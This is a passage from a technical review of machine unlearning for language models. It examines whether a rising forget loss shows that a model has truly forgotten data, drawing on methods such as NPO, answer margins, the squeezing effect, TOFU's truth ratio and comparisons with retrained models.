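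On TOFU, forget quality under NPO reached a plateau after several passes through the data and stayed there. Only versions of NPO achieved a forget quality above 0.05 on the 5% task. On the 10% task, only NPO with a retain loss did so while preserving most of the model's utility. In the printed examples, the model trained this way answered questions about forgotten authors fluently but incorrectly, and answered other questions correctly.

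### Fixes from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have tried to control gradient ascent without adopting NPO. In *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) combine each forgotten example with several harmless ones, such as similar answers about retained authors. A setting called the smoothing rate controls the mixture. On TOFU's 1% task, the best smoothing rate raised forget quality from 0.054 to 0.40 for OPT-2.7B and from 0.054 to 0.097 for Phi-1.5. For Llama 2, forget quality stayed at 0.0068.

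Those figures are the best of nine smoothing rates, so they probably overstate how well the method works. The best results for OPT-2.7B came from strongly negative rates, which reinforce the harmless answers but push against the recorded answer even harder than plain gradient ascent does. The harmless examples make the updates less destructive, but they put no limit on the forget loss.

Garg and colleagues limit the weights instead. They build on LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. Before adding the product, they pass each of its entries through a sine or hyperbolic tangent function, which keeps the entry between −1 and 1. They then run ordinary gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set.

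For Phi-1.5 on TOFU's 10% task, the sine version reached a forget quality of 0.94 with a utility of 0.52, the same utility as before unlearning. Standard LoRA with the same objective had a forget quality of about 10⁻¹⁵ and a utility of 0.28. Gradients reached a size of about 100,000 with standard LoRA but stayed between 10 and 100 with the sine version. Garg and colleagues claim an improvement of about three orders of magnitude over the strongest baseline. But their results include an existing method, ME+GD, with a forget quality of 0.79 and the same utility of 0.52, so the margin over the best alternative is small.

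Wang and colleagues made the loss's push fade separately for each token by multiplying the token's term by a power of its current probability, which counteracts the factor 1/p. On the 5% task with Llama 2, this kept utility at 0.64, compared with 0.53 for NPO and zero for gradient ascent. They say the method works as a form of early stopping. How quickly the push fades matters. Yang, Wang and their coauthors found that concentrating the token weights too sharply can leave unlearning incomplete, while making them too uniform damages what the model should retain.

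*BLADE* (2026) trains the model to be uncertain about the forgotten text. Its loss is based on entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary. Entropy is at most log V for a vocabulary of V tokens, or 10.8 nats for 50,000 tokens. The loss for each token lies between zero and a chosen fraction of that maximum, so it can't grow without limit as −log p can. According to *BLADE*, stopping short of the maximum matters because plain entropy maximization keeps changing the model even when it is already close to complete uncertainty.

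### Is a bounded loss a better signal?

Bounded and saturating losses make training more stable, but their curves aren't necessarily better evidence of a change in behavior. For any one recorded answer, the probability before unlearning is fixed, so the NPO loss, like the forget loss, depends only on the answer's current probability. Two models with equal forget loss on that answer therefore have equal NPO loss, even if they would write different responses when asked the question. The NPO loss gives the same information on a scale that compresses changes among tiny probabilities, whereas the forget loss exaggerates them.

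The compression flattens the curve. With β = 0.1, the NPO loss completes 93% of its possible fall by the time the answer's log-probability has dropped by 30 nats. Further training looks like convergence, but models on the flat part of the curve can behave very differently because r is computed over the whole answer, not any one token.

Suppose training has lowered the log-probability of a 50-token answer by 60 nats. If the drop is spread evenly, each token has lost 1.2 nats, which takes a token from a probability of 0.9 to 0.27. Many of the recorded tokens could still be the model's first choice. If the whole drop is in the opening word, the model may give the same fact in a different sentence, as in the Charles Darwin example. The NPO weight is 0.005 in both cases, so training has nearly stopped lowering the answer's probability. A flat loss curve therefore doesn't rule out that repeated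 sampling would still produce the forgotten answer.

Applying the weight to each token separately deals with the uneven spread, but the result can still be hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues tried a token-by-token version of NPO on the 5% task with Llama 2. Its storage score on forgotten answers was lower than ordinary NPO's (0.016 against 0.076), and its utility was higher (0.63 against 0.53). But ordinary NPO improved forget quality considerably, while the token-by-token version left it no better than before unlearning. Whether the token-by-token version forgot more therefore depends on which measure of forgetting is used.

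Experiments also show that a stable run can produce a poor result. Wang and colleagues observed that the average NPO weight fell rapidly from 1 toward 0 during training. In their 10% test with Llama 2, NPO reduced the storage score from 0.83 to 0.14 on forgotten answers and from 0.83 to 0.13 on retained answers, so it had not singled out the material it was supposed to remove. When Zhang and colleagues tried to forget half of the fictional authors in TOFU, NPO with the standard retain loss reached a forget quality of only about 0.001. They had to give the retain loss five times as much weight to pass 0.05.

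A loss curve can also flatten because the shrinking gradient from the forget set is now balanced by the gradient from the retain loss. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* that training longer with the same objective can't move a model out of this balance, and found that fourteen unlearning methods nearly always stopped short of the retrained model.

Entropy is a partial exception, because it depends on the probabilities of all the tokens and so has information that the forget loss lacks. But it measures only how widely the model spreads its probability, not which token is most likely. If the recorded token has a probability of 0.05 and the other 49,999 tokens share the rest equally, the entropy is 97% of its maximum. A loss with a target of 90% of maximum entropy would already be zero, but greedy decoding would still choose the recorded token every time.

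## How probabilities can shift while the most likely answer stays the same

Under greedy decoding, the output changes only when a different token becomes the most likely. The forget loss responds to every change in the recorded token's probability, so it can rise a long way while that token remains the most likely. It can also rise because probability has moved to another unwanted word, because the probabilities of a few tokens have changed enormously, or because training has suppressed one unwanted answer among many.

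### When the recorded token keeps its lead

Suppose a model gives the recorded token a probability of 0.90. Unlearning lowers this to 0.40 and raises the next most likely token to 0.30, with the rest spread over other tokens. The loss rises almost ninefold, from 0.105 to 0.916 nats, but greedy decoding still outputs the recorded token. A little more training brings the recorded token to 0.34 and the second token to 0.36. The loss rises by only another 0.16 nats, to 1.08, but greedy decoding now outputs the second token. If a service samples instead, the first rise matters more to its users, because the recorded token's frequency drops from 90% to 40% and then only to 34%.

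The answer margin captures what greedy decoding responds to:

answer margin = log p(recorded token) − log p(strongest competitor).

The margin is the log-probability of the recorded token minus that of the most likely other token. It is positive when the recorded token is the model's top prediction and negative when another token is. In the example, the margin starts at 2.20 or more, because the recorded token has probability 0.90 and no other token can have more than 0.10. It then falls to 0.29 and finally to −0.06. Yin and colleagues base their analysis on the margin because, unlike the loss, it distinguishes a model that spreads probability over many tokens from one that puts most of it on a different token.

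The loss still limits what the margin can be, and two bounds follow from the fact that probabilities add up to one:

- If the loss is below ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the recorded token must be the first choice. Its probability is above one half, so all the other tokens together have less than half, and none of them can match it.
- If the loss is above ln V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the recorded token cannot be the first choice. Its probability is below 1/V, which is the average over the vocabulary, so at least one other token must be above that average. For 50,000 tokens, ln V is 10.8 nats.

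Between these bounds, the loss doesn't determine whether the recorded token is the most likely one. If its probability p is between 1/V and one half, it is the most likely when the other tokens share the remainder equally, because each then has less than p, but not when a single other token has the whole remainder, which is more than one half. The loss is −log p in both cases. At a loss of 5 nats, the recorded token has a probability of 0.0067, so it can be the most likely only if the rest is spread over at least 148 other tokens. That is unlikely in the middle of a familiar name, but less so at the start of an open-ended reply, where many openings are reasonable.

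The same reasoning gives a range for the margin. The strongest competitor has at most 1 − p and at least (1 − p)/(V − 1), so

log(p / (1 − p)) ≤ answer margin ≤ log(p / (1 − p)) + log(V − 1).

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the range of possible margins is 10.8 nats wide regardless of the loss. At p = 0.40, for example, the margin could be anywhere from −0.41 to 10.4 nats.

*When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) helps show how much a model's probabilities must change before its most likely token does. The paper concerns speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check, but its mathematics applies to any two distributions. It measures the difference between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical. The most likely token is certain to stay the same if the gap between the top two probabilities exceeds the square root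 of twice the divergence. The smallest change that can displace it makes the top two tokens equally likely and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. If the top two probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, that change has a divergence of 0.46 nats. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the divergence is only 0.007 nats. A large change in the probabilities early in unlearning may therefore leave the text as it was, while a tiny change later may alter it.

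Margins also determine whether greedy decoding will reproduce a whole answer. If the margin is positive at every position, the model writes the recorded answer word for word, because each correct token keeps the context the same as in the recording. At the first negative margin, the model writes a different token. Later margins are measured in contexts the model no longer reaches on its own, so they can't show whether the rest of its answer gives the same information in other words.

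When a model samples its output, the margin can be as misleading as the loss. The margin is −0.69 when the recorded token has probability 0.30 and its rival has 0.60, and it is the same when the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.02. But sampling produces the recorded token 30 times as often in the first case.

### Where the lost probability goes

When the recorded token loses probability, other tokens must gain it, and gradient ascent gives more to those that are already likely. For one prediction, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p − 1 for the recorded token, as derived in the previous section, and p for every other token, where p is that token's probability. An ascent step therefore lowers the recorded token's logit and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities.

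Suppose token A has a probability of 0.6, token B has 0.3, and the recorded token has 0.1. One ascent step of size 1, applied directly to the logits, adds 0.6 to A's logit and 0.3 to B's and subtracts 0.9 from the recorded token's. After softmax, A has a probability of 0.71, B has 0.26, and the recorded token has 0.03. The loss has risen from 2.30 to 3.63 nats, but A remains the most likely token and its probability has increased. B's probability has fallen even though the training never targeted it. If A begins a harmful reply, the step has made harmful output more likely, even though the rise in loss looks like progress.

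Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the "squeezing effect". They proved that, for a classifier with a softmax output and fixed input features, an ascent step always makes the targeted label less likely and the most likely of the remaining labels more likely. The latter gains probability because its logit rises by at least as much as any other label's, so no other label becomes more likely relative to it. The rest of the untargeted labels generally gain probability if all labels start out about equally likely, and generally lose it if one label already dominates.

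Ren and Sutherland illustrated this with a toy classifier that had 50 labels. When each label started at a probability of about 0.02, lowering the probability of one spread the difference evenly over the other 49. When several labels were likely and they lowered the probability of the top one, the difference went mainly to three other likely labels. When they instead lowered the probability of a label that was already at only about 0.00001, the top label rose sharply and the other labels fell, including the likely ones.

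Continuing to suppress an answer that the model would hardly ever give can change the relative probabilities of the answers it does give. In the three-token example, suppose A has probability 0.600, B has 0.399 and the recorded token has 0.001. One step of size 1 raises A to 0.648 and lowers B to 0.352. The recorded token loses less than 0.001, so nearly all of A's gain comes from B.

The evidence from language models comes mainly from direct preference optimization, which is meant to raise the probability of preferred answers and lower that of rejected ones. Ren and Sutherland tracked many kinds of response during this training and found that nearly all of them became less likely, including the preferred answers. To see where the probability went, they added up the log-probabilities of the most likely token at each position, given the recorded text before it. Over eight passes through the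 data, the total rose from −113 to −63. These runs weren't unlearning, and their objective included an upward push on preferred answers that plain gradient ascent lacks, but they show probability concentrating on a real language model's most likely tokens.

Raising one answer can also cancel the squeezing caused by lowering another. Ren (2025) points out in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* that this happens when training pushes both answers with equal strength in exactly the same context, so that only the logits of the two targeted tokens change. The cancellation is exact for the first token, where both answers follow the same prompt, and weakens as the answers diverge. An unlearning method that trains a replacement answer to the same question should therefore squeeze less than gradient ascent alone. A retain loss doesn't cancel the squeezing in this way because it applies to other prompts.

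### Does ascent flatten the distribution?

The squeezing effect seems to contradict the suggestion by Jang and colleagues that gradient ascent flattens the probabilities. Ren expects the opposite, a distribution that becomes more sharply peaked. Both can be right at different stages of the same run. Suppose the recorded token starts at 0.90, A at 0.06 and B at 0.04, and training again takes steps of size 1 on the logits:

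| Step | Recorded token | A | B | Forget loss (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| 12 | 0.002 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 6.17 | 0.21 |

For the first eight steps, the distribution flattens because ascent lowers the probability of the recorded token, which is the most likely one. Once A becomes the most likely token, each further step raises its probability. By step 12, the distribution is more peaked than at the start.

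*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a "probability seesaw effect" that also depends on the shape of the starting distribution. According to the paper, when several tokens are likely, suppressing the top one promotes the runner-up, which may be just as sensitive. When only one token is likely, suppressing it makes the distribution more even. The table matches this at first, but the even distribution appears to be temporary if ascent continues. The toy calculation holds fixed the features that feed the output layer. In a full network, the updates change those features too, so a real run may not follow this path.

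Leakage depends on the content of A. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, argue that the favored alternatives are often rephrasings of the forgotten answer. They used negative preference optimization to make a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model unlearn 10% of the authors in TOFU. One recorded answer was "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience." Its length-adjusted probability fell from 0.98 to 0.06, equivalent to the average loss rising from 0.02 to 2.8 nats per token. After unlearning, the model replied "She mainly writes in English," and the score for word overlap between its reply and the recorded answer fell from 1.00 to 0.20.

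The forgetting looks substantial by both measures, yet the reply gives the same fact. But English is an easy guess, so a model retrained without the forgotten data might well give the same answer. A question about an unusual birthplace or an email address would be a stronger test.

Li and colleagues respond by also training the model to suppress its own confident predictions. One version of their method targets likely tokens, and another samples whole answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. Both treat the recorded answer as one of several outputs to suppress, which addresses the problem more directly than raising the loss on that answer alone.

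*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* makes the stronger claim that softmax can only displace probability, never remove it, and that some of the displaced probability will inevitably reach answers with the same meaning. The first part is correct, but the second doesn't follow, because the arithmetic guarantees a gain for the strongest alternative regardless of its meaning. If that alternative is a refusal, squeezing makes the model refuse more often. If it is a repeated word, squeezing may contribute to collapse. In the same experiment by Li and colleagues, gradient ascent left the model writing "always" over and over.

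A higher forget loss also doesn't imply that the recorded token's logit has fallen. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* notes that training can lower a token's probability by raising the logits of its competitors. A token with a probability of 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1. If its logit stays fixed while the sum of the exponentials of its competitors' logits grows tenfold, the odds become 9 to 10 and the probability drops to 0.47. The paper therefore proposes a loss that acts directly on the logits of the unwanted words, so that training can't minimize it just by raising the competitors' logits.

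### What an average conceals

Suppose a recorded answer has 20 tokens, one with a loss of 58.1 nats and 19 with a loss of 0.1 nats each. The losses sum to 60 and average 3.0. An answer in which every token has a loss of 3.0 has the same sum and average, but the models that produce these two sets of losses are quite different.

In the uneven case, the model assigns almost no probability to one recorded token. At each of the other 19 positions, the recorded token has a probability of 0.90 and must still be the model's first choice, because its loss is below 0.693. In the even case, each recorded token has a probability of 0.05, which lies between the two bounds, so each may or may not be the first choice.

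The same increase in average loss can also have different effects depending on which word it falls on. In the answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, if the entire increase falls on "typically", the model will avoid that word but can still write "Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes her books in English". If the entire increase falls on "English", the model will name a different language or none at that point, which removes the fact from the sentence.

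*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* divides the words of each forget-set answer into unwanted words, such as a place of birth, and general words, such as "the" and "is". It sorts them either by using GPT-4 or by hiding each word in turn from a small language model and counting the word as general if the model predicts it from its surroundings. Even when training targeted only the unwanted words, the loss on the general words also rose, and the method needed a separate term to limit this. A developer who watched only the average loss over the full answer would have seen a rise that included this damage to ordinary language.

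Averaging the margin over positions has the same weakness. Yin and colleagues observe that easy tokens, on which even a retrained model is confident, would dominate a plain average. They therefore measure each answer only at the position where the model's distribution has the highest entropy. They present this position as a practical proxy for the answer's most fragile point and don't assume that the sensitive information is there.

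Average perplexity over generated text can also mislead about how fluent the text is. Xu and colleagues tested unlearning in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using questions about private information. After gradient ascent with a retain loss, perplexity on the model's replies to forget-set questions fell from 8.60 to 1.33, normally a sign of more natural text. But GPT-4o's rating of their fluency, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.90 to 1.01. Repeating one word produces low perplexity because each repetition is easy to predict. On TOFU, a model trained with one version of negative preference optimization had a perplexity above one billion but a fluency of 3.76, probably because a few extreme replies dominated the mean perplexity.

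### One recorded answer among many

Even a perfect measurement of the recorded answer's probability covers only one string. Suppose the recorded reply to a harmful prompt has a probability of one in a million, and all harmful replies together have a probability of 0.5. If the recorded reply's probability falls to zero and all other replies keep their relative proportions, its loss rises from 13.8 nats to infinity, but the chance of a harmful reply falls only from 0.5 to 0.4999995.

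The probability of a long reply is usually far below one in a million. If a 50-token answer has an average loss of 2.5 nats per token, its probability is about 5 in 10⁵⁵. A model could answer the prompt for years without writing that exact text, so erasing it has almost no direct effect. Erasing it can reduce harm only if the model also becomes less likely to give similar replies, and researchers have to measure how far the forgetting spreads.

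Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, measured it on 21 tasks, each reduced to a choice between two answers. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on up to 1,000 examples of a task with the right answers, then trained it again on the same examples with random ones. To see how far the forgetting reached, they tested the model on new examples of the task and computed

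forget ratio = (accuracy before forgetting − accuracy after forgetting) ÷ (accuracy before forgetting − 0.5).

A ratio of 1 means that the model's accuracy has fallen to chance, and a ratio of 0 means that it has not fallen. An accuracy of 55% after forgetting gives a ratio of 0.89 if the model began at 95%, but only 0.17 if it began at 56%.

The model's predictions became nearly random on the examples used for forgetting. Forgetting spread well to new examples in tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another, but the model still answered physical common sense and science questions accurately, even when the new questions closely resembled the forgotten ones. Using 100 examples instead of 1,000, or reversed answers instead of random ones, made little difference. GPT-J and the much smaller GPT-2 showed broadly the same pattern.

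A task's difficulty didn't predict how well its forgetting would spread. The model's initial confidence and the variety of its internal representations of the questions both predicted this to some extent, and confident answers were harder to change. Training on random answers to science questions left performance on other science questions largely intact but damaged performance on sentence-entailment tasks. The outcome therefore depended more on which task was tested than on which was forgotten.

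These experiments show that training can succeed completely on its own examples while barely changing the model's behavior on very similar ones, and a loss computed on the training examples can't reveal that. They don't show that a model still gives a harmful reply when the forget loss is high, because they used random labels instead of gradient ascent, and a model that picks between two answers has much less freedom than one that writes its own.

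In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) tested measures of unlearning. They used two methods to unlearn a fantasy novel, a set of toxic comments and a body of text about biological weapons from each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, producing 18 unlearned models. They scored each one on the forget set and on a set of related sentences, using seven measures, including the plain likelihood of the text.

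To create the related sentences, the researchers first trained a copy of the original model further on the forget set. They then had the model repeatedly rephrase sentences from the forget set, favoring wording that the extra training had made more likely and steering the model's internal representations of the new sentences away from those of the originals. They kept only fluent sentences that had clearly become more probable after the extra training and whose representations were far from those of the forget set. In 61.1% of the scenarios, a measure's average on the related sentences differed from its average on the forget set by more than half a standard deviation. Most of these differences indicated less forgetting on the related sentences.

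Jia and colleagues chose sentences that were likely to expose disagreement, so the 61.1% doesn't estimate how often unlearning fails on the questions people ordinarily ask. In a preliminary experiment with more natural text, they fine-tuned a model on 12 fantasy novels and the fan fiction based on them, then unlearned one novel. The further a fan-fiction sentence was from the novel in the model's representation, the less forgotten it appeared. But the model had also trained on the fan fiction, so even a model retrained without the novel could have known those sentences. Remembering them would be a failure only if the aim was to make the model forget the novel's characters and plot.

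Forgetting can also spread to facts that weren't targeted. The progress report *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* describes an experiment in which training a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France also made it forget that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. The effect hardly carried over to languages with other alphabets, and the researchers suspect that the model had mostly forgotten what the English word "capital" means in that context. They point out that training can make "Paris" less likely in several ways, including by weakening the general expectation that a noun follows "is". All of these raise the forget loss, but few of them make the model forget the fact itself.

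### What the loss of 60 can mean

Yao and colleagues saw harmful replies at a forget loss above 60. Their model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a token that is still the model's first choice can have a loss of at most 10.8 nats. If 60 is an average per token, at least some of the recorded tokens were no longer the model's first choices.

The average loss doesn't show how many tokens stopped being the most likely choice. If 90% of the answers had an average loss of 66.6 and the other 10% had an average of 0.6, the overall average would be 60, but greedy decoding could still produce that 10% almost word for word. Such an uneven result seems unlikely because gradient ascent targets every answer in the forget set, but three printed replies are too few to rule it out.

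The more natural explanation is that the model was writing harmful text other than the recorded replies. Each recorded reply could account for only a tiny share of the harmful replies the model gave before unlearning. Gradient ascent may have made the recorded wording extremely unlikely while leaving other crude or insulting replies about as likely as before, or even making them more likely through squeezing.

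If 60 is a sum over the answer's tokens, the recorded tokens could still have been the most likely ones. Over a 50-token answer, the average would be 1.2 nats per token, well inside the range where the loss doesn't determine which token is most likely. Over a 100-token answer, it would be 0.6 nats per token. If that loss were spread evenly, every recorded token would be below the 0.693 bound, and greedy decoding would reproduce the full recorded reply. If it were spread unevenly, one word could be blocked while the rest of the reply stayed intact.

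For the reasons given earlier, the plot more likely shows the average, so the replies more likely came from other harmful strings. Comparing the replies from batch 200 with the recorded answers would test this. If they match closely, much of the recorded text was still the model's most likely output. If the replies are harmful but worded differently, the loss was measuring text the model no longer wrote.

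## The case for the loss when it is compared with a model that never saw the data

A forget loss of 60 nats means little by itself, but it is easier to judge against a retrained model's loss on the same answers. In *Attribute-to-Delete*, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) say that unlearning should raise the loss on a forgotten example only until it matches the retrained model's. Someone who holds this view can accept the evidence against the forget loss and reply that the mistake is to assume that a higher loss is better. The loss can still be informative as a measure of distance from the retrained model.

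If the model in the OPT-1.3B experiment had never trained on the unsafe replies in the forget set, retraining without them would have produced the same model. The correct forget loss would then be the starting one, and the entire rise past 60 would be error. But matching that model would have been useless to Yao and colleagues, who wanted to stop its harmful replies. The retrained model is a standard for removing the influence of data, so the best case for the loss applies only to that aim.

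### Why overshooting gives a record away

Suppose that models retrained without a certain medical record, differing only in their random seeds, have an average loss of 2.0 nats per token on it, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A model trained on the record has a loss of 0.2 nats, six standard deviations below that average, so an outsider can infer that the record was in the training data. If gradient ascent then raises the loss to 9 nats, about 23 standard deviations above the average, the outsider can infer that someone tried to delete the record, and has stronger evidence than before that the model was trained on it. The loss would have to be near 2.0 to hide this from the outsider.

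*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) turns this reasoning into a test called U-LiRA. A tester trains many models on a record and then makes them unlearn it, trains many others without it, and collects each group's scores on the record. The attacker then checks which group a given model's score fits better. This requires the model's probabilities, but the model doesn't have to write the record out. So when the goal is to hide whether a record was in the training data, the record's likelihood is close to a direct measure of the harm.

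Overshooting can also show in a model's output. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked image generators for pictures in the style of Van Gogh. Models that had never trained on that style used a consistent but wrong style. Models altered by two unlearning methods avoided Van Gogh's style almost perfectly, according to an image classifier, but their pictures had hardly any style at all. Anyone who noticed this could guess what the developers had removed, which Cho and colleagues call a Streisand effect.

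### How TOFU compares two models

Maini and colleagues based forget quality in TOFU on a ratio rather than on the plain probability of the recorded answer, because two models retrained with different seeds may assign that answer different probabilities even though neither has seen it.

For each question about a forgotten author, GPT-4 writes a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers in the same form. If the paraphrase names historical fiction as an author's main genre, a wrong answer might name romance. Maini and colleagues take the model's probability for each answer, adjust it for length as described earlier, and compute

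truth ratio = average adjusted probability of the wrong answers ÷ adjusted probability of the paraphrased right answer.

If a model gives the right answer 0.60 and the wrong ones 0.15 on average, the ratio is 0.25. A model that has never heard of the author might give them 0.20 and 0.18, for a ratio of 0.9. The adjusted probability is e raised to the negative of the average loss per token, so with a single wrong answer the formula becomes

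truth ratio = e^(loss on the right answer − loss on the wrong answer).

The ratio depends only on the difference between the two losses, so it stays the same if training raises both by 50 nats. It therefore leaves out much of the growth that makes the forget loss hard to interpret.

Next comes the comparison with the retrained model. Each model has one truth ratio per question. For every possible value, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the share of each model's ratios at or below that value, and it takes the largest gap between the two shares. The p-value is roughly the chance of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. That p-value is the forget quality. With n questions per model, it falls below 0.05 when

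largest gap > 1.36 × √(2/n).

For 20 forgotten authors, n is 400, and a model fails only if the gap exceeds 9.6 percentage points. For two authors, n is 40 and the gap must exceed 30 points. A model that has unlearned two authors can therefore differ a good deal from the retrained model and still pass.

The test gives sensible results on models whose training history is known. Maini and colleagues compared versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on different retain sets. On authors that none of these versions had seen, the p-values ranged from 0.77 to 0.99. When they compared a retrained model with one trained on all the authors, the p-value on the 10% forget set was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. They also point out that a collapsed model may give right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities, which can produce the same truth ratios as real ignorance. Forget quality therefore has to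 be read together with model utility.

According to Yoon and colleagues, several later papers use the TOFU benchmark without the retrained model and count failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting. MUSE includes a retrained model but still treats less overlap with the true answers as better. A retrained model may get some answers partly right by sensible guessing, so a model that refuses every question can beat it on that score.

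### When nobody knows the target

Maini and colleagues could retrain their models, but developers in the middle of an unlearning run usually can't, so they don't know what loss to aim for. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "missing targets" problem. The right target also varies between examples, and the loss on some forget examples shouldn't rise at all. Suppose fifty websites carry the same news report and one of them asks for its copy to be deleted. A retrained model would still learn from the other forty-nine, so its loss on the report would be about the same. The loss on some retained examples, meanwhile, should rise if the forget set contains similar material that helped the model predict them.

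Examples that need a higher loss need different increases. Georgiev and colleagues tracked individual images while SCRUB, a popular unlearning method, removed part of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled photographs. On many forgotten images, the model's outputs came close to those of the retrained models and then moved past them, at a different time for each image. An average can hide these differences. If two examples have target losses of 1 and 3 nats but end up at 3 and 1, the average matches its target even though both losses are wrong.

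Georgiev and colleagues tested whether knowing the targets would solve the problem by giving the unlearning procedure a retrained model's outputs. On the forget set and a sample of the retain set, they trained the original model to minimize the squared difference between its logits and the retrained model's. They then compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones by measuring, for each image, how far apart the two groups' distributions of margins were. Matching the outputs brought the groups close together with less than 5% of the compute used for retraining. Training from scratch needed more than 60% of a full run to do as well on the forget set. Running the matching procedure for longer also rarely led to overshooting, because a model whose outputs already match the target has no error left to reduce.

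This is the best evidence that a reference fixes the problem with gradient ascent. It is weaker evidence for the loss itself, because the procedure matched the logits of every label, while the loss uses only the probability of the recorded label.

Georgiev and colleagues then replaced the retrained model's outputs with predictions of them. Their method estimates how much each training example contributes to each output and subtracts the contributions of the forget set. The results were nearly as good, but in their tests of how much computation the method needs, they trained between 1,000 and 40,000 small image classifiers on random parts of the data to get the estimates. A developer can reuse the estimates for many deletion requests, but nobody could train a large language model thousands of times to obtain them. A shortcut that needed a thousandth of the computation gave worse results.

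### When the forget set resembles the retain set

For a forget set chosen at random, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove a limit on how far a retrained model's accuracy on it is likely to stray from its accuracy on unseen data. With n forgotten examples,

probability of a gap of at least ε ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

For 1,000 examples, the probability of a gap of five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. The same reasoning applies to the loss, with some changes to the formula. This supports using the loss, because it gives an approximate target without retraining. On average, a randomly chosen forget set should end up with about the same loss as fresh test data. However, this reasoning gives no target for an individual example, and real deletion requests are rarely random.

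For other forget sets, ascent can move the model away from the retrained one from the start. In a simplified case of Mavrothalassitis and colleagues' analysis of logistic regression, the forget set is a quarter the size of the retain set. One feature appears in 10% of the retained examples and 8% of the forgotten ones, and always predicts the right label. With a mild penalty on large weights (0.01 in their formula), training on all the data gives the feature a weight of 1.72. Retraining without the forget set raises the weight to 1.75, because the feature is slightly more common in the remaining data. Minimizing the retain loss minus the forget loss lowers it to 0.85, because most of the evidence from the forgotten examples cancels the evidence from the retained ones. Stopping early can't help, because any movement toward that solution takes the model further from the retrained one.

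The proof assumes a simplified loss and features that don't interact, and Mavrothalassitis and colleagues acknowledge that more complex models might escape the problem. But their experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that the problem extends beyond the simple case. Most runs of gradient ascent, with or without training on the retain set, either barely changed the model or broke it. No setting made progress on a forget set of especially influential images. On another forget set, some runs that also trained on retained data succeeded, but removing 0.2% of the data took about a quarter of the computation needed to retrain.

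A few runs also seemed to succeed at forgetting ten random images. To find them, a researcher would have had to choose the learning rate and stopping time after comparing each run with the retrained models, which defeats the purpose of unlearning. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this the "Ascent Forgets Illusion". They also warn against benchmarks such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It contains so many near-duplicates that the original and retrained models hardly differ on the forgotten images, so a method that does almost nothing can appear to work.

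*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves a more favorable result for linear models and simple two-layer networks, where a single ascent step succeeds under certain assumptions. Intuitively, training has pushed the loss on memorized examples too low, and a step of ascent reverses some of this. The result is compatible with the failures, since a step of the right size can correct a loss that is too low, but nothing in the method shows when the correction is complete.

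### Loss as a measure of how much data a model has seen

Some researchers avoid the missing target by planning for removal before training starts. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program and Anthropic. The method reserves a small share of the network's weights for knowledge that developers may later want to remove. Examples labeled as containing that knowledge update only the reserved weights. The method switches off those weights for examples labeled as safe, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabeled examples train the whole network. After training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero.

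In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed its knowledge of Spanish. They left some of the Spanish text unlabeled to imitate imperfect labeling. They also trained ordinary models on all of the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish, and plotted each model's loss on Spanish against the number of Spanish tokens it had seen. The curve converts a loss into an equivalent amount of training data. When 20% of the Spanish was unlabeled, the model with Spanish removed had seen 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens, but its loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000. By this measure, about 0.7% of the information had leaked into the rest of the network.

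A forget loss is perhaps most useful when it is compared with the loss of a model whose exposure to the data is known. Knowing that the model predicts Spanish about as well as one that has read 965,000 tokens of it is more informative than knowing that its loss rose by some number of nats, which may or may not be a lot.

Switching off weights can raise the forget loss superficially by making relevant tokens extremely improbable, so for most results Shilov and colleagues first trained a correction to the logits. They left this correction out of the leakage calculation to keep model sizes comparable, which may make the leakage look smaller than it is. In a second experiment, they removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia and checked the loss token by token. The average loss was high because losses had risen moderately across many tokens, not because of a few extreme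 values. The method reduced general performance about as much as a 5% cut in computation would.

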